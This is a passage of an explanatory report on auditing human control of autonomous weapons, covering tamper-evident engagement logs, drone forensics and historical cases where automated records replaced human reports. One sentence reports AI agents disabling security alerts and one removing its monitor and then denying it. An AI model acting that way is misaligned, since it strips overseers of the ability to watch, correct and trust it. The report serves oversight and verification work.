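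The glass box on the weapon partly guards against missing log entries, because it detects firing by itself and would show a launch with no matching command. Another safeguard is to let a system act only after it has saved a record of the action. In Shaw's main experiment, the system saved each decision before announcing it, and announced nothing if it could not save. Shaw crashed, froze, slowed and disconnected parts of the system in 70 runs with 155,946 requests, and every decision that a user received was in the log.

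A weapon that followed this rule would not fire until its record was safely stored. A full disk could therefore stop it from firing in the middle of a fight, and commanders would surely demand an override. Shaw's software has an override, on by default, that lets the action go ahead and leaves a marker showing that a record is missing. The tests also produced 287 records of decisions for which the user never got an answer. Similarly, a logged order to fire would not prove that the weapon fired, which is another reason to have a recorder at both ends.

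Even with complete records from one weapon, an auditor cannot tell whether there is another weapon that makes none. The auditor still needs an independent count of that second weapon's attacks.

In nominal review, the operator approves the strike without examining the case. The record is still genuine and complete, and the inspectors receive an intact video of his hand pressing the button. The seal may even make the problem worse, because an approval with a matching hash looks more convincing than a tick on a form.

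Gubrud and Altmann also want a commander to have enough information to tell combatants from civilians without relying on the machine's assessment, and to hold fire if she lacks it. A recorder cannot show whether she used that information, so an auditor needs a different kind of test, such as an unannounced case with a known answer.

### Conditions for the scheme to work

The times compared in the truck attack are only 0.6 seconds apart, so a small clock error could reverse the result. If the drone's clock is one second slow, the log records the launch at 14:02:57.6, before the command, and a properly controlled attack looks autonomous. If the drone fires by itself at 14:02:57.5 and its clock is one second fast, the log records 14:02:58.5 and the attack passes the check. *NovaFabric* (2026), a system for recording AI agents, adds a time stamp from a trusted outside service to its sealed records.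 The time stamp proves that a record existed by a certain time, but it does not correct the drone's clock, and obtaining it requires a connection.

The recorder also has to be separate from the machine it records, so that the AI system cannot write to the log of its own actions. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had switched off security alerts and another had removed a monitor and then denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

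*Runtime Verification for Trustworthy Computing* (2023) proposes sealing a robot's logs with a separate hardware module, which destroys each part of its secret key after using it. An intruder who takes over the robot then cannot forge old entries. The design assumes that the intruder does not steal the secrets inside the module. This may be reasonable for a hacker who has only a few hours, but an army would have the modules in its own hangars between inspections, along with engineers who know how to open them.

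Gubrud and Altmann would require states to register every remotely operated weapon with the treaty body. That is feasible for large drones, which are expensive and need airfields, but much less so for a weapon that a workshop can build from ordinary parts. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that the Nvidia minicomputer in one Russian attack drone is not on sale in Russia but is available through resale markets.

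The link between the station and the drone must also work, because the station has to send its code to the drone after the attack. If the enemy jams the link in the final seconds, the drone will have no code even though a human chose the target. The Senate bill would allow such an attack, because a drone that loses contact could still engage a target that an authorised operator had already selected, though it could not select a new one. An inspector who finds a launch without a matching code therefore cannot tell from that alone whether the crew broke the rule or the enemy jammed the link.

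Many drones also explode on their targets, destroying their glass boxes. For these drones, Altmann proposes that the drone send its data to the control station before the attack, and that the station compute and store both hashes. This preserves the record but makes it much less valuable, because the control station then produces both of the accounts that were meant to be checked against each other. The record also omits whatever the drone does after its last transmission.

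Even this version would have failed in one reported Ukrainian test. *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) says that drones in a "Terminator mode" killed Russian soldiers near Chasiv Yar without human oversight around the middle of 2024. The public heard of the test only two years later. *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update*, by craigssmith, recounts that Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a gaming entrepreneur who now works for a drone company, said nobody had any connection to the drones in this mode, not even a video feed. If his account is right, the control station could have logged the order to switch modes but nothing about the deaths.

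Ukraine was launching more than 300 long-range drones a day at Russia in August 2026, and President Zelensky wanted 1,000, according to Kryzhanivska (2026) in *Ukraine Drone Brief*. Computing the hashes at that scale would be manageable. *Accountability of Things* (2023) describes a logging scheme for large numbers of small devices in which each device needs to store only one hash, and the identifiers for 1,000 attacks would take up less space than a photograph.

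Inspectors could watch a random sample of the videos instead of all of them. If 1 per cent of the records showed a violation, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of containing at least one.

The glass boxes are the difficult part. A drone that never returns can be inspected only before launch. Inspecting 1,000 drones a day at ten minutes each would take about 167 hours, the full-time work of 21 inspectors. That is affordable, but the inspectors would have to stand in workshops and launch sites that the enemy is trying to find and bomb. Altmann considers the extra cost negligible next to the cost of developing and maintaining the weapons, and says that armed forces already routinely record their remote-controlled attacks. He is probably right about large drones that fly for years. For a disposable drone, whose most expensive part may be a computer worth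 a few hundred dollars, a tamper-resistant recorder could add noticeably to the price.

Eleven years after the original paper, Altmann was still asking engineers to develop and test glass boxes, first in simulations, and to work out rules for weapons that destroy themselves. He also wrote that the possibility of cheating needs systematic study. Until someone does that work, the case for the scheme rests on the mathematics of hashing, which is very strong, and on assumptions about hardware and access that nobody has tested against an army that wants to cheat.

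### Evidence from wreckage and behaviour

All of these difficulties arise because the user of the weapon makes the record. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, proposes relying on evidence that the user cannot avoid leaving behind. Drones crash in very large numbers, and the other side can collect them. Investigators can then examine the hardware and look for flight logs, images and software. A drone with no means of receiving commands very likely operated by itself. A drone without a specialised AI chip probably could not have done so. Finding such a chip proves little, however, because a human may still have chosen the target.

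Behaviour on the battlefield can also suggest that weapons are operating without human control, such as when a weapon reacts faster than any person could or hundreds of drones respond together to something unexpected. Altmann lists similar signs, including a swarm that splits into more groups than a plausible number of operators could direct, but he would use them to decide which records to request. Kallenborn treats such behaviour as evidence in itself. He acknowledges that drones on pre-programmed GPS routes can also look coordinated, so an observer would need to see them adapt to events.

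Investigators have already used this method. On 6 July 2026 Russian drones hit a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Ukrainian experts concluded that the drones had chosen their final targets themselves, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times report. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and none of the roughly six drones in the group was transmitting radio signals. The computer in the drone that struck the city was not encrypted, so the experts could read the terrain images it used to stay on course. They said its code showed what kinds of target it had learned to recognise.

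None of this required a treaty, registration or Russian cooperation. But the evidence comes from Ukrainian officials, who have an obvious interest in the conclusion. They showed reporters the wreckage of two drones of the same kind, but Meduza notes that the wreckage of the one that killed the three people does not appear in the article. Russia's failure to encrypt the computer also helped investigators. Kallenborn warns that advanced military drones may have strong encryption or destroy themselves to prevent this kind of examination. A state that expects investigators to look for antennas could also fit one and not use it.

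Forensic evidence is most useful for establishing whether a human could have intervened at all. The missing antenna in Zaporizhzhia is good evidence that nobody could have called off the attack in its last moments, and a sealed log from the Russian side would hardly have been more persuasive. If a drone does have a working radio, its wreckage may contain the video it transmitted, but it will not show how long the operator looked at the video, how many other cases he had that hour, or whether he had ever refused one.

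## What happened when machine records replaced human reports

Nobody has tried sealed engagement logs on an army that wants to cheat, but governments have several times replaced a human report with a machine record of the same thing. Four cases show how much the figures changed and who could still influence them afterwards. In two, investigators compared airmen's claims with photographs or video. The other two concern air pollution readings in China and the Afghan army's payroll.

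### Night photographs of British bombing

Early in the Second World War, the Royal Air Force's Bomber Command relied almost entirely on its crews' reports of where their bombs had fallen. The Air Ministry wanted a way to check those reports, and by 1941 the RAF was fitting cameras under its bombers. Releasing the bombs triggered the camera, so a crew could not pick a better place to photograph afterwards.

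Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, had a civil servant named David Bensusan-Butt compare 633 of these photographs with the crews' claims. The Butt Report of 18 August 1941, which covered night raids in June and July, found that only one in three aircraft whose crews claimed to have attacked the target had come within five miles of it.

| Target or conditions | Aircraft within five miles, among those claiming an attack |
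|---|---|
| All targets | 1 in 3 |
| French ports | 2 in 3 |
| Germany as a whole | 1 in 4 |
| The Ruhr, Germany's industrial centre | 1 in 10 |
| Full moon | 2 in 5 |
| New moon | 1 in 15 |

Even these figures are generous, because a circle with a radius of five miles covers almost 79 square miles, and Butt left out the aircraft that never claimed to have reached the target.

Most of the crews were probably mistaken rather than lying. They were six times as likely to get within five miles of the target under a full moon as under a new one, as one would expect if they were lost. This doesn't prove they were honest, since a dishonest crew might also have preferred a dark night, and the photographs recorded only where the aircraft was. But after hours over a blacked-out country, a crew could easily bomb a wood and sincerely believe it was Essen, and some people in the RAF were not surprised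 by the results.

The Butt Report is better evidence that machine records can correct honest mistakes than that they can prevent gaming, because a crew that believes its own report has no reason to interfere with the camera.

The photographs were also not a random sample, since many bombers still had no camera. The force as a whole did worse than one in three if squadrons gave the cameras to their best crews, and better if they gave them to crews they doubted. Senior RAF officers argued that Butt's statistics were faulty and commissioned another study. It used the damage to British cities to calculate that 4,000 bombers could destroy 43 German towns, but did not address whether the bombers could find them. Post-war research supported Butt, finding that 49 per cent of the bombs Bomber Command dropped between May 1940 and May 1941 fell in open country.

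The RAF owned the cameras and film, but someone outside the RAF did the counting, for a man the prime minister listened to. This probably mattered as much as the cameras. In September 1941, Bomber Command set up its own Operational Research Section, a group of scientists who studied its operations, according to the chronology in the Air Ministry's *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963).

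Better information did not quickly produce better bombing. A Canadian official history says Bomber Command's raids on Essen, Cologne and other cities in April 1942 were just as bad as before, and that photographs rarely showed the target. By then Cherwell had proposed that the RAF stop attempting precision and bomb whole urban areas instead. A city is much larger than a factory, so more bombs would count as hits even if aim did not improve.

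### Video of American bombing in 1991

Fifty years later, in the war against Iraq, American F-117 stealth bombers recorded the picture their pilots saw while aiming a laser at the target. After each night's raids, analysts in the 37th Tactical Fighter Wing, which flew the bombers, watched the tapes and entered hits and misses in a database.

In its own history, on the Pentagon's document archive GulfLINK (1996), the wing claimed 1,669 direct hits and 418 misses. It gave the hit rate as 75 per cent, but the two numbers give 80 per cent, the rate the Department of Defense reported to Congress. Another part of the history on GulfLINK attributes 17 hits and seven misses in one wave of attacks in late January to "a review of F-117A target tapes", so a reader could easily have taken the totals for a machine record.

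The General Accounting Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress, examined the database behind the claim. Its report, *Operation Desert Storm* (1997), found problems with 535 of the 1,677 reported hits, or 32 per cent.

| Problem with the reported hit | Number of hits |
|---|---|
| The database gave a distance by which the bomb had missed its aiming point | 360 |
| There was no video | 96 |
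| The recorder had failed, or the tape did not show the impact | 69 |
| The analyst's remarks contradicted the hit, such as "Dud wpn" | 49 |
| At least one of these problems | 535 |

If all 535 were misses, the hit rate would fall from 80 per cent to about 55 per cent, so GAO put the true rate between the two. The 55 per cent figure is probably too low, because half of the 360 bombs with a recorded distance landed within about five metres of the aiming point. One of the wing's intelligence officers argued that a large bomb landing four feet from a radar would still have the intended effect. But the wing also credited a hit to a bomb that landed 164 metres away.

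Between 175 and 214 hits are doubtful for reasons other than a recorded miss distance. Removing them would lower the hit rate to roughly 70 per cent. The wing's wartime intelligence chief told the investigators that the wing could justify counting small misses as hits, but could not justify counting a hit when the video did not show the impact.

GAO's covering letter gives a lower range, 41 to 60 per cent, and compares it with the Pentagon's 80 per cent. This comparison is misleading because the lower range is the chance that a *scheduled* strike would hit, and on a quarter of scheduled strikes the aircraft dropped nothing, usually because of the weather. In its reply, the Pentagon conceded that its 80 per cent had been exaggerated, but it mistook the 41 per cent for the share of delivered bombs that were on target.

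The cameras did not settle how accurate the F-117 was, because the wing loosened its scoring rules during the war. In peacetime training, a bomb without video counted as a miss, and one that landed more than three feet from the aiming point was a "gross error". The wing dropped both rules and accepted the pilots' word for the 96 hits without video. It justified this by citing the F-117's superior accuracy, which the tapes were supposed to establish. Air Force analysts were much stricter with pilots of the A-10, a ground-attack aircraft, and credited them with one destroyed tank for every three they claimed.

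By the time GAO arrived, nobody could rescore the whole campaign because some tapes were missing or mislabelled and the wing had recorded over others. The Los Angeles Times' *Gulf War's Workhorse Weapons Lose Accuracy Points in Analysis* reported that the Pentagon was still refusing to show the public any video of a miss more than a year after the war.

Butt and the wing's analysts both worked from air force film, but the analysts were scoring their own unit. An army would have much the same problem if it kept full video of its operators but let the operators' own brigade decide which reviews were adequate.

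### Automatic air monitors in China

The best evidence that automation can stop deliberate misreporting comes from China. Local officials there had good reason to report clean air, because their promotion depended partly on meeting targets and the central government could not easily check their figures. The most important pollutant was PM10, airborne particles up to ten micrometres across.

Monitoring stations already measured PM10 with instruments, but local environmental bureaus collected the readings and submitted them to the central authority, which did not validate them. A bureau could leave out the worst hours or write down a lower number. Under the new system, which the first cities had to adopt by January 2013, stations sent their readings to central government in real time and the public could see them every hour.

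Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, studied 654 stations in 123 cities. They used a regression discontinuity design, which looks for a sudden jump on the day a rule changes. In simplified form, for each station:

*P*ₜ = *a* + *βD*ₜ + *f*(*t*) + *e*ₜ

Here *P*ₜ is the reported pollution on day *t*, and *D*ₜ is 0 before automation and 1 afterwards. The smooth function *f*(*t*) captures gradual trends, which may differ before and after the change, *β* is the jump in reported pollution at automation, and *e*ₜ is the remaining noise. Real pollution changes with the weather and the season, but it should not jump just because a city connects its monitors to Beijing. An upward jump in the reported figure therefore suggests that the earlier reports were too low.

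Reported PM10 jumped by about 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35 per cent of the average level after automation. Greenstone and colleagues separately compared cities that automated in January 2013 with cities that had not yet done so, and found that the increase lasted through the following year, at roughly 24 to 32 per cent.

They tested several other explanations. The air had probably not got worse, because neither satellite measurements of haze nor the air monitors at American consulates in five Chinese cities showed a jump. The new system required at least 20 hours of readings for a daily figure, up from 12, but this change alone could not produce the jump. Some cities might have chosen a convenient date to switch, such as the start of a cleaner season, but the jump was even larger, at 57 micrograms, among the 84 cities that switched on the central government's deadline.

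The figures for other pollutants are good evidence that the misreporting was deliberate, because honest errors would not have been concentrated in PM10, the pollutant that affected careers. PM10 determined a city's official pollution index more than 90 per cent of the time, so there was little to gain from underreporting anything else. After automation, reported nitrogen dioxide rose by only 6 per cent, and sulphur dioxide showed no statistically significant change.

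Not every city seems to have cheated. Greenstone and colleagues could estimate the jump separately for 74 cities and found a statistically significant increase in 33. In 12 cities the estimated jump exceeded 75 micrograms. Under-reporting was worse in poorer and more polluted cities, where accurate figures would presumably have been most embarrassing.

Garnache, Ghosh and Gibney (2024), in *Replication*, reproduced the results and found that they still held with different weather data and statistical choices. One subset of the data showed a jump in the satellite measurements, but it was too small to matter and did not appear in the full sample. Garnache and colleagues concluded that the jump did not invalidate the original findings.

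Reported PM10 pollution rose after local officials lost control of the monitoring stations' readings. The stations had already been producing good readings, and the equipment and measurement method did not change, so this case differs from those in which a machine replaced a person.

Officials who can no longer change a reading can still interfere with the air that reaches the instrument. Greenstone and colleagues mention press reports of people spraying water in front of monitors, although they suspect this was less common than ordinary misreporting. In 2016, officials in Xi'an blocked air samplers with cotton gauze, and a court later sent them to prison. In Linfen, a coal city in Shanxi province, people acting for local officials blocked or sprayed the equipment at six stations about a hundred times in a year.

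This kind of cheating takes more work than editing a spreadsheet, because someone has to reach the station before the reading is taken, return whenever the air is bad, and avoid witnesses. The central system also raises an alert when nearby stations disagree. If one station reports 60 micrograms while three neighbours report 150, an inspector knows which station to check for gauze. Officials can avoid the alert by tampering with all four, but then they need more accomplices. The lasting rise in the reported figures shows that, at least in the first year, tampering fell far short of offsetting the effect of automation.

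### Fingerprints and the Afghan payroll

Afghan commanders, like South Vietnamese commanders before them, collected pay for invented men, known as "ghost soldiers". The United States was paying many of the salaries, and in 2016 the American command that funded the Afghan forces ordered a new computer system, the Afghan Personnel and Pay System, to link each person's pay to a biometric record such as fingerprints.

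In May 2019 the command stopped using the Afghan units' own reports of their strength and began counting the people in the system. The total was 272,465, compared with 314,242 a year earlier, according to the *Quarterly Report to the United States Congress* (2019) from SIGAR, the US Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction. By July the count was down to 253,850. USAID OIG (2019), the American aid agency's inspector general's office, attributed the lower number to the system's use of biometric data to confirm that people were really serving.

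SIGAR warned that the command had switched to the system before everyone was enrolled, which might explain part of the fall of about 42,000. In February, only 91 per cent of the soldiers and 69 per cent of the police whom the Afghans reported had valid entries in the system. The figures do not support the description of the fall in Task & Purpose, a military news site, as a purge of non-existent soldiers. They also do not support the Afghan defence ministry's statement to TOLOnews, an Afghan broadcaster, that the army had no ghost soldiers.

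The previous quarter's reports implied about 191,000 soldiers and 117,000 police. If 9 per cent of the soldiers and 31 per cent of the police had no valid entry, a rough calculation puts the number missing from the system at about 53,000. The count fell by only about 35,000 between those reports and May. Unfinished enrolment could therefore explain the whole fall, but so could ghosts, because nonexistent personnel would also be difficult to enrol.

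The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the Planning for and Implementation of the Afghan Personnel and Pay System* (2019) found that the payroll's biometric check relied on numbers that staff at the Afghan ministries typed in by hand. The payroll was not connected to the biometric database, so it could not verify that a number was real, and it accepted a fake one. Staff had also entered records through an older personnel system, which accepted question marks as a date of birth. American officials had access to both the payroll and the biometric database and could have compared them, but they told the Inspector General that they did not review the records.

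A scanner had read somebody's fingerprints, but the payroll received only what a clerk had typed. Even a genuine fingerprint would have proved only that a person existed when he enrolled. Pay also depended on attendance, which ministry staff entered themselves.

The problems continued after the system was supposedly complete. SIGAR's *DOD's Salary Payments to the Afghan Ministry of Defense* (2022) examined 175,195 records and found 7,100 duplicate national identity numbers and 1,009 invalid ones, including "X" and "0". One record listed 2050 as the year the person joined the army. Another 7,714 records had control numbers that were not in the biometric database, and the United States had paid at least $11.3 million to the people listed in them.

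Careless typing can also produce a duplicate, so these errors do not prove that the people were invented. About 95 per cent of the identity numbers had neither fault, but any invented person with a plausible, unique number would also be in that group.

The Americans often bypassed the system. SIGAR found that the command had paid $191.9 million in salaries that it calculated outside the system. In November 2019, for example, the command multiplied an average payment of $487.79 by an estimated 180,000 people and authorised $87.8 million for two months' pay. Two months earlier, it had paid $32.4 million for people who were not registered. Pentagon officials later suggested that the command may have made that payment to maintain morale or avoid bad publicity.

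The Afghan finance ministry could also alter the payment data after it left the system. Pentagon officials said such changes were "really undetectable" as long as the total stayed the same. Someone could, for example, move $200 from one soldier's pay to another's. If the Americans had kept a hash of the original payment file, they could have detected the change.

The original contract had required a direct link to the biometric database. The two governments did not sign an agreement to build it until February 2021, and the Afghan government collapsed that August before the link was finished. Pentagon officials said that in the meantime they had compared the databases by hand and removed more than 20,000 people, but they gave SIGAR no documents to support this.

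### Conditions that an engagement log would need to meet

| Case | Source of the record | Who controlled it | Outside check | Effect on the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British bombing, 1941 | Camera triggered by the bomb release | The RAF, but a civil servant did the scoring | Post-war research | Only 1 in 3 claimed attacks came within five miles |
| F-117 bombing, 1991 | Video from the aircraft | The wing that flew the missions and scored them | GAO, years later and with tapes missing | Hit rate of 80 per cent became 55 to 80 per cent |
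| Chinese air pollution | Monitors already in use | Local bureaus, then central government in real time | Satellites, consulates and nearby stations | Reported PM10 rose by 35 micrograms |
| Afghan payroll | Biometric scans, copied by clerks | Afghan ministries | Occasional audits | Strength fell by 41,777, perhaps partly through unfinished enrolment |

The Chinese study is the strongest evidence among these cases because only it can separate the effect of automation from other changes with much confidence. It suggests that the important step is taking records away from the people they measure before those people can edit them. That step was missing in the F-117 and Afghan cases, where the wing kept its own tapes and the ministries still entered their own data.

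An engagement log could meet this condition if its hash went to an outside body quickly. But the Chinese arrangement was stronger than the one Gubrud and Altmann propose. The central government received the readings themselves, so it could compare stations every hour and notice when one looked odd. A treaty body that held only hashes and times could not spot a suspicious pattern of approvals this way.

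The device also has to measure what matters. A PM10 monitor does this, and so did the RAF's cameras. An engagement log accurately records when commands were given and weapons were fired, but it is a poor measure of an operator's judgement, just as fingerprints were a poor measure of an Afghan soldier's attendance. If the operator has to enter in the log that he has "reviewed collateral damage", that entry is still self-reported.

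Greenstone and colleagues could rule out a real change in air quality because satellites and consulates had measured it independently. Radar, wreckage and witnesses can similarly confirm that a logged attack took place, but no outside instrument can confirm that the operator thought about the target.

Even when records are automated, people choose who scores them and by what rules. The F-117 wing had strict scoring rules in peacetime and relaxed them when the results began to matter. For human-control metrics, an outside body would need to define an attack, an approval and an adequate review before the fighting started, and a commander should not be able to change those definitions during it.

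Finally, someone with power over the people keeping the records has to want accurate figures. China's central government wanted to know which cities were missing their targets, and it could order them to connect their monitors. The American command in Kabul could withhold money from the Afghan ministries, but it also wanted the soldiers paid and the army kept together. A defence ministry that wants to know how its brigades use autonomous weapons is in a similar position to Beijing, so automatic logs should help it a great deal. A treaty body checking that ministry is in a weaker position because a state can refuse to connect its monitors.

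## Missing and selective records

Selective logging, in which genuine records give a false picture because others are missing, can happen in four ways. A crew can switch the recorder off or point it elsewhere. Someone can lose or overwrite the record. A unit can put an attack in a category that nobody reviews. A government can release only the records that suit it.

### Cameras that are off or pointing elsewhere

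Talon Anvil was a secret American strike cell, an operations centre that directed air attacks by video and radio. It carried out much of the air war against the Islamic State in Syria. In December 2021 the New York Times reported that the cell had turned drone cameras away from targets shortly before impact to avoid filming the result. Officers denied that this was part of a wider pattern. *U.S. Strike Cells*, a reply on the website of West Point's Lieber Institute, also disputes the newspaper's account of how such cells worked.

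An analyst who captured strike imagery gave a similar account to the journalist Azmat Khan (2021), in *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes*. He said superior officers would often "tell the cameras to look somewhere else" when they knew they had just hit a bad target. He spoke anonymously and may have been one of the sources for the other article. Operators can also turn a camera away for good reasons, such as following an escaping fighter. An auditor could rarely determine the motive from one video, but with all of a cell's logs could check whether its cameras were turned away more often over crowded streets than over empty fields.

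Better figures on this problem exist for police body cameras, because outsiders can often count the encounters that an officer should have filmed. In July 2026 the Citizens Police Oversight Commission (2026), an independent agency in Philadelphia, published an audit of the city's 22nd District. The commission took a random sample of incident reports and looked for the matching videos. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that officers recorded 23 of the 83 encounters that required footage, or 28 per cent. Footage was most often missing for calls to premises, which include domestic incidents and reports of a person with a weapon.

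Officers had started 88 per cent of the existing videos properly from standby and had put 97 per cent in the right category, so an auditor who began with the videos would have rated the district very highly. Even the 28 per cent figure may be too high, since an encounter that nobody wrote up could not have entered the sample.

Other districts did much better. The Citizens Police Oversight Commission found the required footage for 73 per cent of incidents in the 15th District, and its 2025 audit of the 24th District found it for 88 per cent (64 of 73). But the incidents sampled in the 24th were all vehicle stops, which officers may find easier to remember to film than calls to someone's house.

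Officers also fail to record serious incidents. The Los Angeles Times' *22% of LAPD officers failed to promptly activate body cameras* (2021) covers cases in which police used force. The Utah Investigative Journalism Project's *Failure to activate* describes an officer who failed to turn on his camera 103 times in three months. His department noticed when a lieutenant looked for footage of a suspect who had confessed to arson and attempted homicide.

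Automatic activation probably helps. In Atlanta, cameras now start when an officer draws a gun or switches on a patrol car's lights and sirens, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Atlanta Police body camera audit*. The share of encounters on video rose from 33 per cent in 2016–18 to 88 per cent in 2024. Batteries also improved over that period and supervisors now review videos at random, so automatic activation may not explain the whole increase. *Audit: Bodycam Use Improving among Atlanta Police Officers* (2025) notes that about 20 per cent of the recordings still started late or ended early.

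Letting officers choose when to record may also affect how they act. *Increases in police use of force* (Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues, 2016) analysed ten trials involving 2,122 officers in eight police forces. Each week the researchers randomly assigned shifts to have cameras or not. Officers with cameras were supposed to record every encounter from the moment they left the car, but many forces let them decide when to record.

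| What happened at the site | Sites | Use of force on camera shifts, compared with shifts without cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Officers followed the rules and had no choice about recording | 3 | 37 per cent lower |
| Officers chose when to record on camera shifts, but left cameras off on the others | 3 | 71 per cent higher |
| Officers chose when to record on both kinds of shift | 4 | No difference |

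On average across all ten sites, the cameras had no effect. The difference between the groups is striking, but the researchers randomised shifts, not the freedom to choose. A force that follows an experimental protocol closely may also supervise its officers more closely in other ways. The figures for force also came from the officers' own reports, so some of the change could be in reporting. A later randomised trial in Brazil supports the idea that cameras can restrain police. In *Monitoring Technology*, Barbosa, Fetzer and colleagues (2021) found 61 per cent less use of force on dispatches with cameras, and slightly fewer incomplete written reports.

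An engagement log should start automatically, ideally when the crew arms the weapon, and the crew should have no switch to stop it. The crew can still choose where the camera points.

### When no footage means no casualties

In the American air war against the Islamic State, missing records often helped to close cases, even though they ought to make investigators more suspicious.

Khan's evidence comes from the military's confidential assessments of reports that its strikes in Iraq and Syria had killed or injured civilians. The New York Times obtained 1,311 of these assessments, covering September 2014 to January 2018, in which the military had judged 216 reports credible. Investigators relied mostly on video, visiting the site of a strike in only one case and interviewing witnesses or survivors in two. In many cases, the unit that had carried out the strike also examined it.

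Investigators sometimes rejected an allegation because there was no video to review. When an allegation depended on video, losing the footage therefore had the same result as footage showing that the unit was innocent. Some files cite "equipment error" or state that no aircraft had recorded the strike. In other cases, the unit could not or would not find the footage, or had not kept it as the rules required.

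Very short footage could have the same effect. On 6 January 2017 a strike in the Zerai neighbourhood of Mosul killed 16 civilians, including three children of Rafi Al Iraqi. The military reviewed 1 minute and 22 seconds of video from after the strike, saw no dead civilians and rejected the allegation. Rescuers often waited before approaching a bombed building because they feared a second bomb, so a video this short could easily end before anyone carried a body out. The Pentagon acknowledged the deaths in September 2020, after years of follow-up by the newspaper.

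Analysts' scans for civilians before an attack could be as short as 11 seconds. An engagement log would correctly record that a check took place. If the metric were only the share of attacks with a civilian check, an 11-second scan would count as much as an hour-long one.

More than half of the rejected allegations failed because the military found no matching strike in its logs, or found too many possible matches. In one declassified assessment, CJTF-OIR (2022), the American-led coalition's headquarters for the war, reviewed an allegation of civilian casualties near an Iraqi or Syrian village in May 2017. The log listed several strikes there, but the staff could not match any of them to the description and the video, so they closed the case. This is reasonable if the log is complete, but Khan found that many logs were incomplete or inaccurate, and that the coalition often knew it.

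Automatic logs would make such searches much more reliable, since the weapon would record its time and position. But if one weapon's log were missing, a false finding of "no matching strike" would also be more convincing.

### The Baghuz strike

On 18 March 2019, an American F-15E bombed a crowd on a river bank near Baghuz, the Islamic State's last stronghold in Syria. The special operations task force behind Talon Anvil had called in the strike. The New York Times' *How the US hid an airstrike that killed dozens of civilians* (2021) reports that analysts in Qatar were watching the site through a better drone camera that the task force did not know about. One analyst typed that the aircraft had just dropped a bomb on 50 women and children.

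Lieutenant Colonel Dean Korsak, an Air Force lawyer in Qatar, ordered the units to preserve their video and reported a possible war crime. He also told his superiors of concerns that the task force was adding details to the strike log to justify the attack as self-defence. Gene Tate, an evaluator at the Pentagon inspector general's office, later obtained video from several drones but could not find footage from the drone the task force had used to call in the strike.

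The Army's account is very different. US Army Forces Command's *Review of the Civilian Casualty Incident that Occurred on 18 March 2019* (2022) summarises an inquiry under General Michael Garrett, whose team examined 124 documents and 29 hours of video. Garrett found that the commander had acted lawfully on the information he had. He agreed with an earlier decision that the complaint to the inspector general was unsubstantiated, and said some of the complaint's assertions rested on false or inaccurate information. He found many late reports and missed steps, but no evidence that anyone had meant to hide anything.

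The full review is classified, and the public summary does not mention the strike log. Garrett may have found that nobody added the details, or that somebody added them for an ordinary reason, such as completing a hurried entry once the fighting stopped. Human Rights Watch criticised the inquiry in *US: Flawed Military Review of Civilian Casualties in Syria* (2022) because there was no sign that the investigators had spoken to anyone outside the American military.

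If an outside body had held a hash of the log from that morning, it could have determined whether anybody changed the log, but not whether the strike was self-defence. The best evidence against the task force's account came from a second camera that the task force did not control.

### Categories that escape review

Calling a strike self-defence also affected who checked it beforehand. Lawyers and intelligence analysts normally reviewed strikes, but troops in immediate danger could skip most of this review. By late 2018 the task force was claiming self-defence for about 80 per cent of its strikes, although its soldiers were usually well behind the front line. Some of these claims were surely justified, because the rules also covered local allies, who were doing most of the fighting. But an audit of human control that exempted self-defence strikes would miss about four-fifths of this unit's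 attacks and give other units a good reason to claim self-defence more often.

An unfinished investigation can also keep a strike out of official reports. The task force's own inquiry into Baghuz had concluded that four civilians died, but the headquarters in Baghdad never closed the case, so the strike did not appear in the Pentagon's reports to Congress. US Central Command, which oversaw the war, blamed an "administrative oversight", according to Just Security's *Centcom's Full Statement on Baghuz Strike* (2021). After Garrett's review, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin wrote in a US Department of Defense memo that failing to complete the reporting steps could deprive the department of vital information. Congress received incomplete figures even if Garrett is right that nobody intended this.

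American air monitoring has a similar weakness. Local agencies use a list of 143 codes to explain missing readings or qualify the readings they submit, and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets them interpret the codes themselves. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) describes a 2024 audit in the San Francisco Bay Area that examined about 20 data points in detail. It estimates that over three years the local agency would submit 446,004 data points for fine particles alone, including 2,964 codes for missing readings. An agency that expected a smoggy day could schedule monitor maintenance for that day with little risk that an auditor would question the missing readings. The inspector general found no proof that any agency had done so.

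### Releasing some records and withholding others

The Pentagon had published fewer than 20 of the assessments that Khan studied. The New York Times began requesting the rest in March 2017 and had to sue to get them. At least 2,866 assessments existed, and the Times had received less than half of them, so Khan's percentages may not hold for the others.

Governments sometimes withhold records even when doing so does not improve their image. The Pentagon publicly called its August 2021 drone strike in Kabul, which killed ten civilians, a "tragic mistake". Yet JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report* (2023) describes how the Times had to sue again to get 66 partly redacted pages of an investigation into the strike. Some of this secrecy protects sources and methods from enemies, but an outside auditor cannot easily tell these redactions from ones that hide embarrassing information.

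Random selection is a good answer to this problem, because a force that must produce the logs the treaty body chooses cannot send only its best ones. The force can still claim that some of the chosen logs are missing, so the auditor needs a way to judge such claims.

### Do the gaps come when someone expects bad results?

Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, a paper that the Review of Economics and Statistics published in 2026, developed a test for suspicious gaps in air pollution data. Local governments in the United States run the monitors, and they also issue public alerts when they forecast dirty air. Mu and colleagues checked whether the monitors stopped more often on alert days. In its simplest form, the test compares two shares:

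Δ = (share of readings missing on alert days) − (share missing on other days)

If the monitors break down at random, Δ should be close to zero. An investigator does not need to know what the missing readings would have been. The alert is useful because the government that controls the monitor also issues the alert, which shows what that government expected before the reading was due.

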